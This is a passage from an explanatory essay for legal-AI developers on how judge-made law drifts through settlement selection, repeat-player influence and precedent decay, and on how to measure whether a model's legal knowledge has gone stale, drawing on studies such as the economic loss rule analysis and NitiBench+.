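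Negligence is a vague standard, and courts define it one case at a time. If most judgments clear the doctor, the case law gradually covers far more of what doctors may do than of what they may not. Hylton suggests that this may help explain why American courts came to judge doctors by the custom of their own profession. He gives a similar explanation for several nineteenth-century rules of American negligence law that favoured railways. In his account, railways that knew they had been careful fought their cases to judgment and won. The historian Morton Horwitz thought instead that judges wanted to subsidise the industry.

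The best evidence Hylton cites comes from claims about defective products. Plaintiffs won 25% of claims based on accident law, where the manufacturer usually knows more about the design, and 57% of claims based on a contract or warranty, where it doesn't have that advantage. If manufacturers won only because they had more at stake in future cases, they should have done well in both. The comparison suggests that better information helps manufacturers win, but courts also apply different legal tests to the two kinds of claim, and contract law often favours the consumer.

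Hylton leaves out strategic behaviour for simplicity, and this probably exaggerates the effect. If careful doctors are the ones who refuse to settle, a refusal is evidence that the doctor was careful. A patient who understood this would lower his estimate of his chance of winning, and more of the careful doctors' cases would be settled or dropped.

The resulting bias in the law may be harmless or even useful, since a careful doctor can teach the court what good practice involves. Hylton worries more about lawyers who know a judge's prejudices better than their opponents do. These lawyers win more often than they should, and the judge's prejudices become part of the rule. Hylton expects their advantage to fade as the losing side learns what to expect, unless that side appears in court too rarely to learn. A rule shaped by careful doctors and one shaped by these lawyers could look much the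 same in a data set of outcomes.

### Disputes that the current rule prevents

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, argued in 1992 that even judges who sincerely want the best rule cannot count on finding it. Her reason, as Rubin (1998) summarises it in *Judge Made Law*, is that judges see only a biased sample of possible cases, and the sample depends on the rules already in force. In *The Quality of Law*, Hadfield (2006) contrasts judges with a legislature, which can at least try to investigate everyone a rule affects.

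One of her examples is a rule that forbids manufacturers to confine each dealer to a territory. Some of these restrictions only raise prices. Others help customers, because without them a dealer has little reason to spend money advising people who can then buy from a cheaper dealer nearby. Suppose 100 manufacturers would like to restrict their dealers, 70 for useful reasons and 30 for harmful ones. The ban deters 65 of the useful restrictions and 15 of the harmful ones. If the rest end up in court, the judge sees 5 useful restrictions and 15 harmful ones. He will reasonably conclude that three quarters of them are harmful and keep the ban, although only 30% of the restrictions manufacturers wanted were harmful. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why more litigation under the same rule might never expose the mistake.

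The legal philosopher Schauer argues that common-law systems prefer to make rules in real disputes because the facts are concrete, but that an unrepresentative case can lead to a worse rule than abstract reflection would. This weakens one argument for law as a reward target, that real disputes force courts to work out their principles in detail, because courts do this only for the disputes they see.

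Hadfield's later paper models how new information reaches a court. Judges start out not knowing how a rule works in practice, and defendants decide whether to pay to inform them through evidence and argument. Courts adapt the rule only if the evidence costs no more than the amount at stake, judges have enough to gain from adapting rules, and judges don't make too many mistakes. Defendants who deserve to win are more likely to pay, because their evidence is more likely to help them. If those who deserve to lose pay for misleading evidence, courts learn more slowly.

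### Investing in legal change

A group of companies or lawyers can pursue favourable precedents together, much as it would lobby for a statute. Zywicki (2002), in *The Rise and Fall of Efficiency in the Common Law*, sets out the model that Paul Rubin and Martin Bailey developed. The most a group will spend to obtain a rule, D, depends on what the rule is worth each year, V, and how many years it is likely to last, L:

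D = V · L

Ignoring interest, a rule worth 1 million a year is worth 20 million if it lasts twenty years, but only 1 million if the next court is likely to discard it. Strong precedent therefore makes capturing the courts more profitable, because the rules an interest group wins last longer. A rule is worth less to the group when the people who would lose can escape it, for example by writing a different term into their contracts. Zywicki argues that England's older courts resisted capture partly because they treated precedent as weak and competed with each other for cases.

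How the law changes depends on who has something at stake. If both sides have equally large stakes, their spending tends to cancel out and the law moves toward efficiency. If both have small stakes, it drifts at random. If one side has more at stake and can organise, the law moves in that side's favour. Rubin credits Jack Hirshleifer with the general point that the law can come to favour whichever party finds it easiest to organise, whether or not the rule is efficient.

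In the more hopeful models, the side that gains from an efficient rule spends more on litigation and so tends to win. *Common Law and Statute Law* (Rubin, 1982) reports an objection from the economist Gordon Tullock. Interest groups spend on lobbying in the same way, so anyone who expects lawsuits to produce efficient precedents should also expect lobbying to produce efficient statutes, and few economists do.

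### When the other side organises too

Customers and accident victims also have organised allies. Their lawyers handle hundreds of cases, even though each client may have only one. Rubin and Bailey argue that American plaintiffs' lawyers, working through their trade association, did more than anyone else to shape modern accident law, and moved it in plaintiffs' favour. Depoorter and Rubin explain why the lawyers' opponents found it harder to respond. Manufacturers concentrate on the case in front of them, and antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to coordinate. Insurers want to pay less today, but they sell more insurance in the long run if lawsuits become more expensive.

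Plaintiffs also choose where to sue. In a model by Vincy Fon and Francesco Parisi that Depoorter and Rubin describe, plaintiffs bring borderline claims before sympathetic judges but not hostile ones. Sympathetic judges therefore get more chances to set precedents, and the law expands even if neither side cares about future cases. The effect should be weaker in countries where judges do not sign their opinions, because plaintiffs can't easily tell which judges are sympathetic.

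Settling does not always keep a bad result quiet. Depoorter and Rubin note that lawyers and journalists pass on news of unusually generous settlements, which then become the starting point for the next negotiation. A firm that pays to avoid a precedent may therefore create something close to one. Some plaintiffs also pursue cases they expect to lose, because a sympathetic loser can persuade a legislature to act.

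Organised opposition would reduce the skew in the settlement example. If a lawyers' association persuaded 20 of the 40 settling customers to hold out for judgment, the firm would win 50 of 80 cases, or 62.5%, instead of 83%. But the two sides offset each other only if they are about equally strong, and the lawyers on each side represent their clients' interests imperfectly. Plaintiffs' lawyers gain from higher awards, but also from uncertainty and expensive procedures that don't benefit their clients. Defence lawyers also earn more when litigation is costly. The customers who eventually pay for that litigation through higher prices are too scattered to take part.

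Scholars still disagree about whether repeat players win because of experience, wealth or better cases. Much of their litigation also offers little chance to change a rule. Grossman, Kritzer and Macaulay (1999), in *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead*, point out that some suits by repeat players against one-shotters are mass processing that bears little resemblance to a full trial. *Why the "haves" do not necessarily come out ahead* examines a private British ombudsman scheme that handles complaints informally, outside the courts, and tentatively suggests that large firms have less scope there to use cases to shape the rules because the standards are so loose. A developer looking for labels that repeat players have not shaped might find them in such a scheme, although loose standards also make labels less consistent.

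The theory therefore gives good reason to expect judgments to be unrepresentative in many areas of law, but it does not predict which side will benefit. Companies have the advantage in some areas and plaintiffs' lawyers in others, and a civil rights organisation or a union can pursue favourable legal rules as skilfully as an insurer.

### Cheaper litigation

Lawyers spend much of their time reading and writing, which language models can speed up. Thompson (2024) argues in *AI and the law* that this will lead to more trials and faster legal change in some areas. In his example, a used van explodes and the buyer sues the dealer. Suppose the damages are 100,000, the buyer puts his chance of winning at 60%, the dealer puts it at 40%, and a trial would cost each of them 12,000.

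| | Trial costs 12,000 each | Trial costs 9,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Least the buyer will accept | 48,000 | 51,000 |
| Most the dealer will pay | 52,000 | 49,000 |
| Result | Settlement | Trial |

Cutting costs by a quarter is enough to send this dispute to court. Thompson cites an early experiment in which AI made people 12% to 32% faster at legal tasks, so a cut of that size is plausible, although faster work may not lower bills.

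Thompson expects AI to have its largest effect in accident law, because strangers have no contract to settle disputes in advance. In contract law, AI also makes it cheaper to write thorough agreements, which leave less to dispute, so the number of lawsuits could rise or fall. He relies on Rubin and Priest to conclude that accident law will move toward efficient rules more quickly, so all the objections to their models apply to his conclusion too. For example, if Landes and Posner are right that frequent litigation can entrench a bad rule, cheaper trials will entrench it sooner.

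AI could also reduce the number of trials by improving predictions. If a good forecasting model convinced both the buyer and the dealer that the buyer had a 50% chance of winning, the buyer would accept as little as 41,000 and the dealer would pay up to 59,000, leaving room to settle even with the lower costs. Thompson acknowledges this possibility but leaves it out of his analysis.

Repeat players complicate the prediction. If the dealer is a national chain and a loss would cost it another 50,000 in later cases, it would pay up to 0.4 × 150,000 + 9,000, or 69,000, to settle. The buyer would still accept 51,000, so they settle however cheap the trial has become. AI might therefore produce many more judgments in disputes between one-shotters, while cases that could overturn a rule that a repeat player wants to keep continue to settle before judgment. On the other hand, AI gives one-shotters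 some of the expertise that only repeat players used to have. In Hadfield's model, cheaper evidence would let more people teach the courts how a rule works in practice, but it would also let more people mislead them.

Court records already show that litigants use AI. By late 2025, judges in several countries had identified hundreds of filings, some by lawyers and many by people representing themselves, that cited cases a language model had invented. These are only the filings with obvious errors, and they don't show whether, as Thompson predicts, more disputes now end in judgment.

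### When a model learns from its own decisions

Judges' staff use AI too. In October 2025, two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that AI had contributed to faulty orders they had withdrawn. An intern had used ChatGPT in one case, and a law clerk had used the search tool Perplexity in the other. Lawyers discovered the problem by noticing mistakes in the text, and nobody would have had the same reason to question an order that AI had drafted well.

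In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association, a private body whose arbitrators give binding decisions, introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties submit on documents alone. The association trained the system on past construction awards, and a human arbitrator reviews each new award before issuing it. If the new awards later become training data, the system will learn partly from its own output.

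Extending the settlement example gives an estimate of how much this matters. Suppose a model has learned from the 60 judgments that the firm wins 83% of the time, and judges adopt its answer in 30% of disputes. In the other 70% they apply the original rule, which favours the firm half the time. Out of 100 disputes, the firm would now win 0.3 × 83 + 0.7 × 50, or about 60. It settles 32 of the 40 it would lose, so it wins 60 of the 68 judgments, or 88%. The developer retrains the model on those judgments and repeats the process until the numbers stop changing.

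| Share of disputes in which judges adopt the model's answer | Disputes the firm would eventually win, out of 100 | Firm's eventual share of judgments |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 83% |
| 30% | 62 | 89% |
| 60% | 77 | 94% |
| 100% | 100 | 100% |

If the firm never settled, the model would start at 50% and stay there, whatever share of its answers judges adopted. In this example, settlements skew the data, and the loop magnifies that skew and changes the law itself. The calculation exaggerates the effect by assuming that the model does not use the facts of each case. It also understates the effect, because it assumes that judges who decide for themselves ignore the growing number of precedents in the firm's favour.

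A developer could break the feedback loop by leaving out decisions that a model helped to write, or by giving them less weight. This would require another field in the record for each label, and courts would have to disclose when they had used AI, because the text of a judgment doesn't normally reveal it.

Disclosure by courts would not help when the model influences which cases people bring. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that claims about hidden fees will fail. Lawyers who rely on it will advise their clients to drop such claims, and no court will decide one. The training data for the next version of the model will then contain no judgment showing that the prediction was wrong.

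## Finding out how a given area of law is moving

Economists have given reasons why judge-made law might settle, swing back and forth, or shift in favour of organised litigants. A developer has to look at the decisions in a given area to find out which is happening. Niblett, Posner and Shleifer (2010), in *The Evolution of a Legal Rule*, did this for one rule about construction losses, using every state appellate decision they could find from 1970 to 2005. Posner and Shleifer had both worked on theories in which judge-made law improves over time, but they did not find that this rule had improved.

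### One rule in 461 disputes

The economic loss rule limits lawsuits in tort, the branch of law that covers accidents and other wrongs outside a contract. If a builder installs windows carelessly and they let in the rain, the owner can't sue in tort for the cost of refitting them because she has lost only money, though she may still have a claim under her contract. If the rain also ruins her furniture, she can sue in tort. The modern rule comes from a 1965 California case about a truck with defective brakes, and courts began applying it to construction in the 1970s.

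Construction is a good place to look for convergence. Owners, builders and suppliers can nearly always agree on terms before work starts, so letting them escape those terms through a tort suit is probably inefficient. The industry is also stable and works much the same way across the country. If the law moves toward efficient rules, courts in different states should end up with the same rule.

Niblett and colleagues found 1,171 cases in a database search. They dropped irrelevant cases and those from trial or federal courts, then split appeals that contained separate disputes and removed disputes with no tort claim on appeal, which left 461. For each, they recorded the state, date, parties and claims, whether the parties had a contract, and the main exception, if any, that the court used to let a tort claim go ahead.

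They sorted the exceptions into two groups: generally recognised ones, such as fraud or damage to other property, which the vast majority of states accept, and idiosyncratic ones, which some courts use and others reject. For every decision that used an idiosyncratic exception, there was a case with similar facts in which a court had applied the rule. In 2005, for example, the Colorado courts held that a builder owed a duty in tort to a homeowners' association, while a Utah court had held the opposite in 2001.

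| What the court did | Disputes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Applied the rule | 290 | 63% |
| Used a generally recognised exception | 114 | 25% |
| Used an idiosyncratic exception | 57 | 12% |

This coding makes convergence testable. Both groups should shrink over time if courts were moving toward a rule without exceptions, but only the idiosyncratic group should shrink if they were moving toward a rule with a few sensible exceptions.

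### The turn in the 1990s

The law seemed to be settling for about twenty years, as courts used exceptions less and less until the early 1990s. By the middle of the decade, the idiosyncratic ones had fallen to about 10% of cases, but then they became more common again and were still rising when the data ended. Niblett and colleagues remark that if they had written the paper ten years earlier, they would have concluded that the law had converged. They would have had 25 years of decisions to support that conclusion. They found no change in the economics of building to explain the reversal.

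The statistical evidence for the turn is good but not overwhelming. The U-shaped trend in all exceptions is significant at the 1% level. The rise in idiosyncratic exceptions after 1995 is significant only at the 10% level, which is unsurprising because the whole data set contains only 57 of them. Gaps in the early data probably don't explain the turn. The search missed many older cases that don't mention the rule by name. Plaintiffs were more likely to win those cases, so complete data would probably show a steeper fall before the 1990s.

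Courts had been applying the exceptions less often, but a developer checking the rule in 1995 could have found reason to doubt that courts were abandoning them. In 61 further cases across the whole period, the court accepted an idiosyncratic exception as valid but held that the plaintiff's facts did not fit it. A count of exceptions applied leaves these cases out because the plaintiff lost. When Niblett, Posner and Shleifer included them, the downward trend before the mid-1990s was no longer statistically significant.

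Dissents also suggest that the law was unsettled. At least one judge dissented in 11 of the 57 decisions that used an idiosyncratic exception (19%), compared with 10 of the 114 that used a recognised one (9%). The dissenting judges heard the same case as the majority, which helps answer the objection that the idiosyncratic exceptions were correct on facts missing from the data. The difference is significant at the 5% level, but the two rates would be the same if six fewer of the idiosyncratic decisions had drawn a dissent.

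### What moved the rule

From the mid-1980s, as courts closed off older claims, plaintiffs relied less on negligence and more on fraud and negligent misrepresentation, which the rule is less likely to block. This shift explains some of the growth in recognised exceptions, but not the idiosyncratic ones. New legal theories should have produced new exceptions, but courts were adopting exceptions that other courts had already rejected.

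The parties' economic power had some effect. Niblett and colleagues classed individual homeowners, residents' associations and small builders as weak, and developers, manufacturers, architects and commercial owners as strong.

| Plaintiff | Defendant | Disputes | Idiosyncratic exception used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 73 | 12% |
| Weak | Strong | 152 | 18% |
| Strong | Weak | 34 | 18% |
| Strong | Strong | 202 | 7% |

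Courts seem to have stretched the law for weak plaintiffs, and this holds after controlling for the state, the year and whether there was a written contract. Sympathy can't explain why strong plaintiffs did just as well against weak defendants, but the 18% figure represents only six of 34 cases.

The pattern doesn't look like capture by manufacturers or developers, who would usually want fewer exceptions. Capture is still possible, because the coding records how powerful a party was but not how often it went to court, who its lawyers were or which other disputes it had settled.

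States differed widely. Among the five with the most cases, New York courts used exceptions in 16% of disputes and California courts in 53%. Exceptions were becoming rarer in California and more common in Florida, Illinois and New York. Neither region, economic growth, the method of choosing judges nor a measure of judges' political ideology explained how often courts used them. The ideology result doesn't fit a simple account in which judges with opposing views replace each other's rules, although a judge's general politics may not predict his views on builders.

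Experience slightly reduced the use of idiosyncratic exceptions. States with more cases used fewer of them, and a state's first ten decisions were more likely to use one than its later decisions. But states with at least ten cases produced 76% of the idiosyncratic exceptions after 1997, so inexperienced courts were not the main source of the new growth.

Courts changed the economic loss rule mainly by distinguishing earlier cases. In Gennaioli and Shleifer's model, distinguishing improves the law on average, but with this rule it kept producing exceptions that courts elsewhere had considered and rejected. One rule in one industry can't refute the theory. The law may also be settled within particular states, so any label for this rule has to name the state.

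### Measuring breaks in four million opinions

Reading decisions this closely works for one rule but is too slow for a whole legal system. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *When Common Law Ages*, a different team from the LEGIT researchers, studied citations instead, in 3,976,542 US opinions from 1800 to 2000. They calculated a disruption index for each opinion, which measures whether later courts cite it in place of the precedents it relied on or together with them:

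D = (n_only − n_both) / (n_only + n_both + n_earlier)

Here n_only is the number of later cases that cite the decision but none of its precedents, n_both is the number that cite the decision and at least one of them, and n_earlier is the number that cite the precedents but not the decision. If these numbers are 50, 20 and 30, D is (50 − 20)/100, or 0.30. D ranges from −1, when every later case cites the decision along with at least one of its precedents, to 1, when every later case cites the decision without them.

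*Brown v. Board of Education* scores 0.33, compared with an average of about 0.1 for decisions around 1954. *Plessy v. Ferguson* scores 0.03, and *Strauder v. West Virginia* (1880), which stopped states from excluding Black people from juries, scores 0.36.

Most of the tenfold gap between the scores for *Plessy* and *Brown* comes from n_earlier. Of the later cases that cite *Plessy*, 34% also cite its precedents, compared with 22% for *Brown*, so without n_earlier *Plessy* would score 0.32 and *Brown* 0.56. The published figures imply that only about 9% of the later cases counted for *Plessy* cite *Plessy* itself, compared with about 59% for *Brown*. A score near zero can therefore mean that a decision followed precedent or that later courts mostly ignored it.

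Average disruption fell sharply during the nineteenth century and levelled off in the twentieth, in both state and federal courts. It rose briefly in federal courts in the 1870s, after the Civil War. The US Supreme Court is the main exception. Its scores rose around the 1960s and again around 2000, and its decisions are on average more than three times as disruptive as those of the lower federal courts.

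Lee and colleagues suggest two causes for the decline. The first is the volume of precedent, which may make it harder for judges to change direction. The number of cases grows with population raised to the power 1.74, so when the population doubles, there are about 3.3 times as many cases. The second is political division on the Supreme Court, which may make lower-court judges cautious because they can't predict how the Court will review their decisions.

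The evidence for both is weak. The link with volume disappears in the analysis that covers only 1937 to 2000 and adds the justices' politics. The measure of political division has one value for the whole country each year, and the same analysis controls for everything that courts share in a given year, so it should be unable to isolate any effect of division. Even if division does make lower courts cautious, Gennaioli and Shleifer's prediction that polarised judges overrule each other more could still hold, because their model applies to courts that are free to overrule, and most of the four million opinions come from courts that have to follow a higher one.

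A more basic problem is that missing data can produce a decline. If an opinion has no recorded references, no later case can be counted as citing its precedents, so it automatically scores 1 once any case cites it. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) traced a well-known decline in the disruptiveness of scientific papers and patents to records like this, most of them for documents that did have references. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) adds that the index tends to be too high for papers with very few references.

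Early American opinions are probably vulnerable to the same error, because judges often relied on English cases, which a database of US decisions doesn't contain. Lee and colleagues repeated their analysis counting only citations from the first 20 years, and again without n_earlier. The decline remained, but neither check removes opinions with no recorded references, so the size of the nineteenth-century decline is uncertain. The contrast between the Supreme Court and lower courts is more reliable, because Supreme Court opinions tend to cite more cases, so missing references should inflate the lower courts' scores more.

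### How fast precedents lose citations

Another group of studies measures how quickly courts stop citing a decision. In *Legal Precedent* (1976), Landes and Posner treated precedents as a stock of capital that loses value as society, statutes and judges change. Their main sample was 658 federal appeals court decisions from 1974 and 1975. The median age of the precedents cited in them was 9.8 years for Supreme Court decisions and 4.3 years for decisions from other courts.

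Those ages exaggerate the loss of value, because courts were writing more opinions every year and there were more recent ones to cite. Landes and Posner corrected for this by dividing C, the number of citations to decisions from t years ago, by I, the number of opinions that courts wrote in that year. They then estimated the yearly depreciation rate δ from:

ln(C/I) = a − δ · t

Suppose judges cite last year's opinions 100 times and opinions from twenty years earlier 20 times. The raw count falls by about 8% with each year of an opinion's age. If courts wrote 1,000 opinions last year and 500 in the earlier year, citations per opinion fall from 0.10 to 0.04, or about 4.6% a year.

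Most of the estimates were between 2% and 7% a year, but some areas of law aged much faster.

| Precedents of the federal appeals courts | Yearly depreciation | Time to lose half their value |
|---|---|---|
| Common law | 4.2% | 17 years |
| Tax | 5.2% | 13 years |
| Labour law | 11.8% | 6 years |
| Civil rights | 33.1% | 2 years |

Civil rights law was changing rapidly because of new statutes and a large number of cases. Its estimated rate comes from only 43 decisions, so the order of the areas is more trustworthy than the exact rates.

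*The Citation and Depreciation of U.S. Supreme Court Precedent* (Black and Spriggs, 2013) covers all 6,299 Supreme Court decisions from the 1946 to 2004 terms. The Supreme Court's citations to a decision fell by 65% in its first ten years, and by 81% between its first year and its twentieth. The appeals courts' citations fell by 72% and 85%. Citations to older precedents fell much less, by 11% in the Supreme Court and 30% in the appeals courts between the ages of 40 and 50.

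Landes and Posner estimated that citations to Supreme Court precedents fall by an average of 3.8% a year. At that rate, a decision would still get about half as many citations after nineteen years, whereas Black and Spriggs found that it gets 19% as many. Part of the difference is probably because Landes and Posner fitted one constant rate to about a century of citations, which averages the steep early loss with the slower loss later.

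Black and Spriggs also found that few characteristics of a decision affect how fast citations to it decline. Lee Epstein pointed out in a 2014 review for the legal website Jotwell that the political distance between the justices who decided a case and those now sitting made virtually no difference. She mentions two decisions from 1985, *United States v. Riverside Bayview Homes*, which the justices were still citing, and *Cornelius v. Nutt*, which they were not.

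Courts may cite a decision less often even though its rule is still in force. Judges may prefer to cite a newer case that repeats the rule, or the rule may be so clear that nobody litigates it. A drop in citations is therefore a reason for a developer to check a label based on the decision, but not proof that the label is wrong.

### Stable law with sudden breaks

The citation studies are consistent if most courts follow established lines of precedent while a few high courts and legislatures redirect those lines. Ash, Chiopris and colleagues (2026), in *Continuity and change in US legal tradition*, found both kinds of behaviour in 760,000 federal opinions. An algorithm grouped the opinions by which ones cited each other, without information about their subject. Some groups lasted more than a century, while others appeared in one period and vanished. The short-lived groups contained only about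 6% of the opinions.

Ash and colleagues then looked at what happened after Congress passed the statute that became most important to a group. Over the next 15 years, the share of citations going to statutes rose by about 6 percentage points more than in unaffected groups. The precedents judges cited also became about two years younger on average. Major statutes therefore seem to displace some older case law as well as add to it.

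The pace also varies by field outside the United States. *Temporal Decay of Co-Citation Predictability* (2026) took the list of statutory articles that a Ukrainian court had cited, hid one article at a time, and tried to predict it from the rest. The predictions became much worse over the years in civil and administrative law but held up well in criminal procedure.

Citation measures can miss gradual changes like those to the economic loss rule. A court that adds an exception will often cite the old line of cases along with the new one, which the disruption index counts as continuity. The rule could look stable in the citations while courts were deciding some homeowners' cases differently. A developer can use citations to find sudden breaks across a large data set, but has to read decisions, or have a model read them, to find gradual changes.

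### A checklist for one area of law

The following steps apply to a single legal question, such as whether a homeowner can sue a builder in tort for purely financial loss.

1. Code the rules and not the win rates. List the competing rules and exceptions, then record which one each appellate decision states, including any exception the court accepts but doesn't apply. Win rates can stay near 50% even when the rule changes. Language models can do much of the reading. *From Punishment to Protection* (2026) had one trace six decades of US juvenile justice law, with instructions to base every claim on the opinions supplied and to report the limits of the evidence. A lawyer should still check a sample, since instructions alone can't guarantee that a model ignores what it already knows.

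2. Plot the results by year and by jurisdiction. A national average would hide the opposite trends in California and Florida. Mark the dates of new statutes, agency regulations and changes in a court's membership on the same chart.

3. Watch for dissents and for splits, in which federal appeals courts disagree on the same question. Beim and Rader (2019), in *Legal Uniformity in American Courts*, found that the Supreme Court resolved a third of the splits that arose between 2005 and 2013, always within three years. The rest kept producing lawsuits and did not fade on their own. A developer who finds a split more than three years old should therefore keep separate labels for each region and not wait for a national answer. New splits are common. Nearly 100 opened or widened in 2025 and remained unresolved, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals*.

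4. Compare who litigates. Record the type of party, how often it appears, its lawyers and the claims it makes. If a trend disappears when the comparison is limited to similar parties and claims, the mix of cases has changed and the rule may not have. Appeals that a party withdraws or settles just before a decision also belong in the record, as does the view of experienced lawyers on how a court would decide the disputes that settle.

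5. Search the wider data for sudden shifts. *Multiscale Euclidean Network Trajectories* (2026) used citation patterns to locate shifts in US cases on police searches around the late 1980s, the early 1990s and the early 2000s. Words can move as well. *Coupled Usage-Sense Processes* (2026) followed 60 legal terms through 100,473 opinions from 1950 to 2020, and traced "privacy" from lawsuits over intrusion and publicity to the "expectation of privacy" that limits police searches. Neither method identifies the new rule, but both can tell a developer where to start reading.

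### How many years of data are enough

The answer depends on how many decisions there are each year and how large a change the developer wants to detect. To compare the share of decisions that use an exception in two periods, p₁ and p₂, a standard formula gives the number of decisions needed in each period:

n = 7.84 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change and a 5% chance of a false alarm. Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% requires 196 decisions in each period. The economic loss data contain about 13 disputes a year, so a developer would need about 30 years of data, split equally before and after the change. Detecting a rise from 10% to 30% requires only 59 decisions in each period, or about nine years of data in total.

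A single state rarely has enough cases to estimate a trend from. If a state has ten decisions and none of them uses an exception, the true rate of use could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. A developer might do better to record the latest ruling of that state's highest court instead.

For a rule with about as many cases as this one, 30 years is a reasonable minimum before calling it settled, and the period should include at least one change in the court's majority. Even then, that conclusion is provisional, because the economic loss rule changed direction after about 25 years of apparent convergence. A developer should repeat the check whenever new decisions arrive, and immediately after a supreme court ruling or a new statute.

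| Evidence | Sign of convergence | Sign of cycling | Sign of capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that decisions state | Courts stop accepting rival rules, even in cases where they don't apply them | A court brings back a rule it had discarded | New exceptions keep favouring the same kind of party |
| Jurisdictions | They move closer together | They reverse when their judges change | They move furthest where organised litigants are most active |
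| Dissents | They become rare | Earlier dissents become majority opinions | They may be rare throughout |
| Splits | They close and stay closed | They reopen | One side avoids the cases that could close them |
| Who litigates | The trend is the same for all kinds of party | Challenges increase after a change in the majority | Repeat players fight strong cases and settle weak ones |
| Data needed | About 30 years at 13 decisions a year | Enough years to include two reversals | Settlement records, since more judgments alone won't help |

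Some areas will fit none of these columns. In the economic loss data, rival exceptions survived, states moved in different directions, and weak plaintiffs gained more than organised industries did. The right entry for such an area is "unsettled", with a separate label for each state and the date of that state's latest ruling.

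## Measuring how stale a model has become

A developer who knows how an area of law is moving still has to find out how far a particular model has fallen behind it. The obvious test is to give the model decided cases and count how often it agrees with the court. Four different failures can lower that count:

- The model doesn't know that the rule has changed.
- The model knows about the change but keeps applying the old rule.
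- The model applies the new rule to an old case.
- The model is right, but the test's own answer has expired.

Newer training data should help a model that has missed a change in the law. It could worsen a model that already applies today's rule to old cases, and it can't fix a bad answer key, so a useful test has to distinguish these failures.

### Old cases and today's law

*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) checked the laws cited in 156,650 Thai court decisions against the text in force on 1 September 2026. In 50.7% of the decisions, at least one cited provision had changed or disappeared since the court ruled.

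| Court | Decisions from | Cites law since amended | Cites law since repealed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court | 1935 | 56.1% | 11.0% | 67.1% |
| Constitutional Court | 1998 | 2.7% | 59.8% | 62.4% |
| Administrative Courts | 2001 | 26.2% | 16.4% | 42.6% |
| Court of Appeal for Specialised Cases | 2016 | 19.3% | 3.9% | 23.3% |

These figures overstate how many labels are no longer correct, because a decision counts if even one of its citations has changed, and some amendments alter only the wording.

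A model can get a case wrong if it reads the wrong version of the statute, as one Supreme Court case shows. An insured woman died without a spouse, children or parents and had not named a beneficiary. Her sister claimed the old-age lump sum from the Social Security Fund. The court ruled against the sister in 2014 because the statute did not include siblings among the relatives who could receive the money. A 2015 amendment added siblings and grandparents, who can now receive it if there are no closer relatives. A model given the case with the 1999 text, which had bound the court, answered that the sister could not receive the money, but with the 2015 text it answered that she could.

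All four failures can occur in this case. If the question is about a sister in the same position today, a model that has never learned of the amendment wrongly answers no, and so does a model that can recite the amendment but follows the 2014 judgment. If the question is about the 2014 case, a model that uses the current list wrongly answers yes. If the question has no date and the answer key comes from the judgment, a model that correctly states today's law is marked wrong. Each of these answers could cite the same section of the Social Security Act, so checking section numbers would not reveal these failures.

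Akarajaradwong and colleagues built a test from 1,670 decided cases and ran it on 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model received the sections of law that the court had relied on, first in the version in force on the day of the decision and then in the current version. Three language models marked the answers on the 0-to-10 scale that Thai bar examiners use, where a wrong verdict earns at most 4.

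| What happened to the law after the decision | Cases | Points lost by reading today's text |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 487 | 0.01 |
| Amended, wording only | 331 | 0.00 |
| Amended, rule changed | 428 | 0.45 |
| Repealed | 424 | 0.79 |

The average loss for all 759 amended cases was 0.25 points. The loss on repealed law was larger partly because the current statute book contains no text for a repealed section, so the models had less information to use.

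The length of an amendment is a poor guide to its effect. Akarajaradwong and colleagues measured the distance between two versions by the three-character sequences they share:

d = 1 − (sequences in both versions / sequences in either version)

If two versions share 90 of 100 sequences, d is 0.10. That was the median for changes of wording, while the median for changes of rule was 0.34. But even rule changes made by shorter edits, with d below 0.24, led to a loss of 0.21 points. In one of them, an amendment to the Bankruptcy Act replaced a reference to "the two preceding sections" with section 115 alone, which removed the protection some good-faith buyers had under section 114. A developer therefore can't find the outdated labels by searching for long edits, so someone has to read each amendment.

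A test that scores only results would not show the loss clearly either. Given the right text, the models agreed with the court in 59.2% of amended cases, compared with 57.6% when given today's text. For repealed law, the figures were 58.4% and 53.9%. Most of the loss was in the reasoning, so a model trained with a result-only reward, like the one in ReGal, could learn bad reasons from outdated law without much change in its score.

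The effects are modest on a ten-point scale. Giving models the court's sections in the right version, compared with giving them none, added between 0.8 and 2.4 points. But the best of the 13 models, Muse Glimmer 30B, lost more than the average, 0.45 points on amended law and 1.35 on repealed law. The leading commercial models were not tested on this part. Given only the question and the decision date, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.40 on a 500-case subset, so the newest models may already be able to recall many old versions of the law. It is still unknown whether outdated text would mislead them.

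### Answer keys that expire

Akarajaradwong and colleagues also examined 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions. Of these, 44 cite statutes in their answers, but only 10 date every question and 9 identify the version of the statute. They count none that grades a model on the version. That count is slightly too low, because two 2026 studies on their list, one of Chinese judgments and one of German statutes, do grade models on it.

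NitiBench contains 3,729 questions on Thailand's Civil and Commercial Code, written against the 2024 text. Two years later, 2.3% of its citations were out of date, including one on the minimum age for marriage. If each outdated citation made an answer wrong, a model that knew all of today's law would score at most 97.7%, while one that knew only the 2024 law could score 100%. The error is small, but it falls entirely on rules that have changed, which are the ones a test of staleness has to get right.

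A developer could avoid expired answers by using only recent cases. NitiBench did this for tax law and ended up with just 50 questions.

### Training on one period and testing on another

The most direct way to measure staleness is to train a model on old court decisions and test it on new ones. In *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Ovcharov (2026) divided 428,000 Ukrainian civil and commercial decisions into three periods: before the war (2008 to 2013), after Russia's annexation of Crimea (2014 to 2021), and since the full-scale invasion (2022 to 2026). The models read the facts and predicted whether the court granted the claim, dismissed it or granted it in part.

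Within each period, Ovcharov trained the models on the earliest 80% of decisions and tested them on the latest 10%. The table gives the results for one of the four models, XLM-R Base. The scores are macro-F1, which penalises both false alarms and missed cases and gives the three outcomes equal weight.

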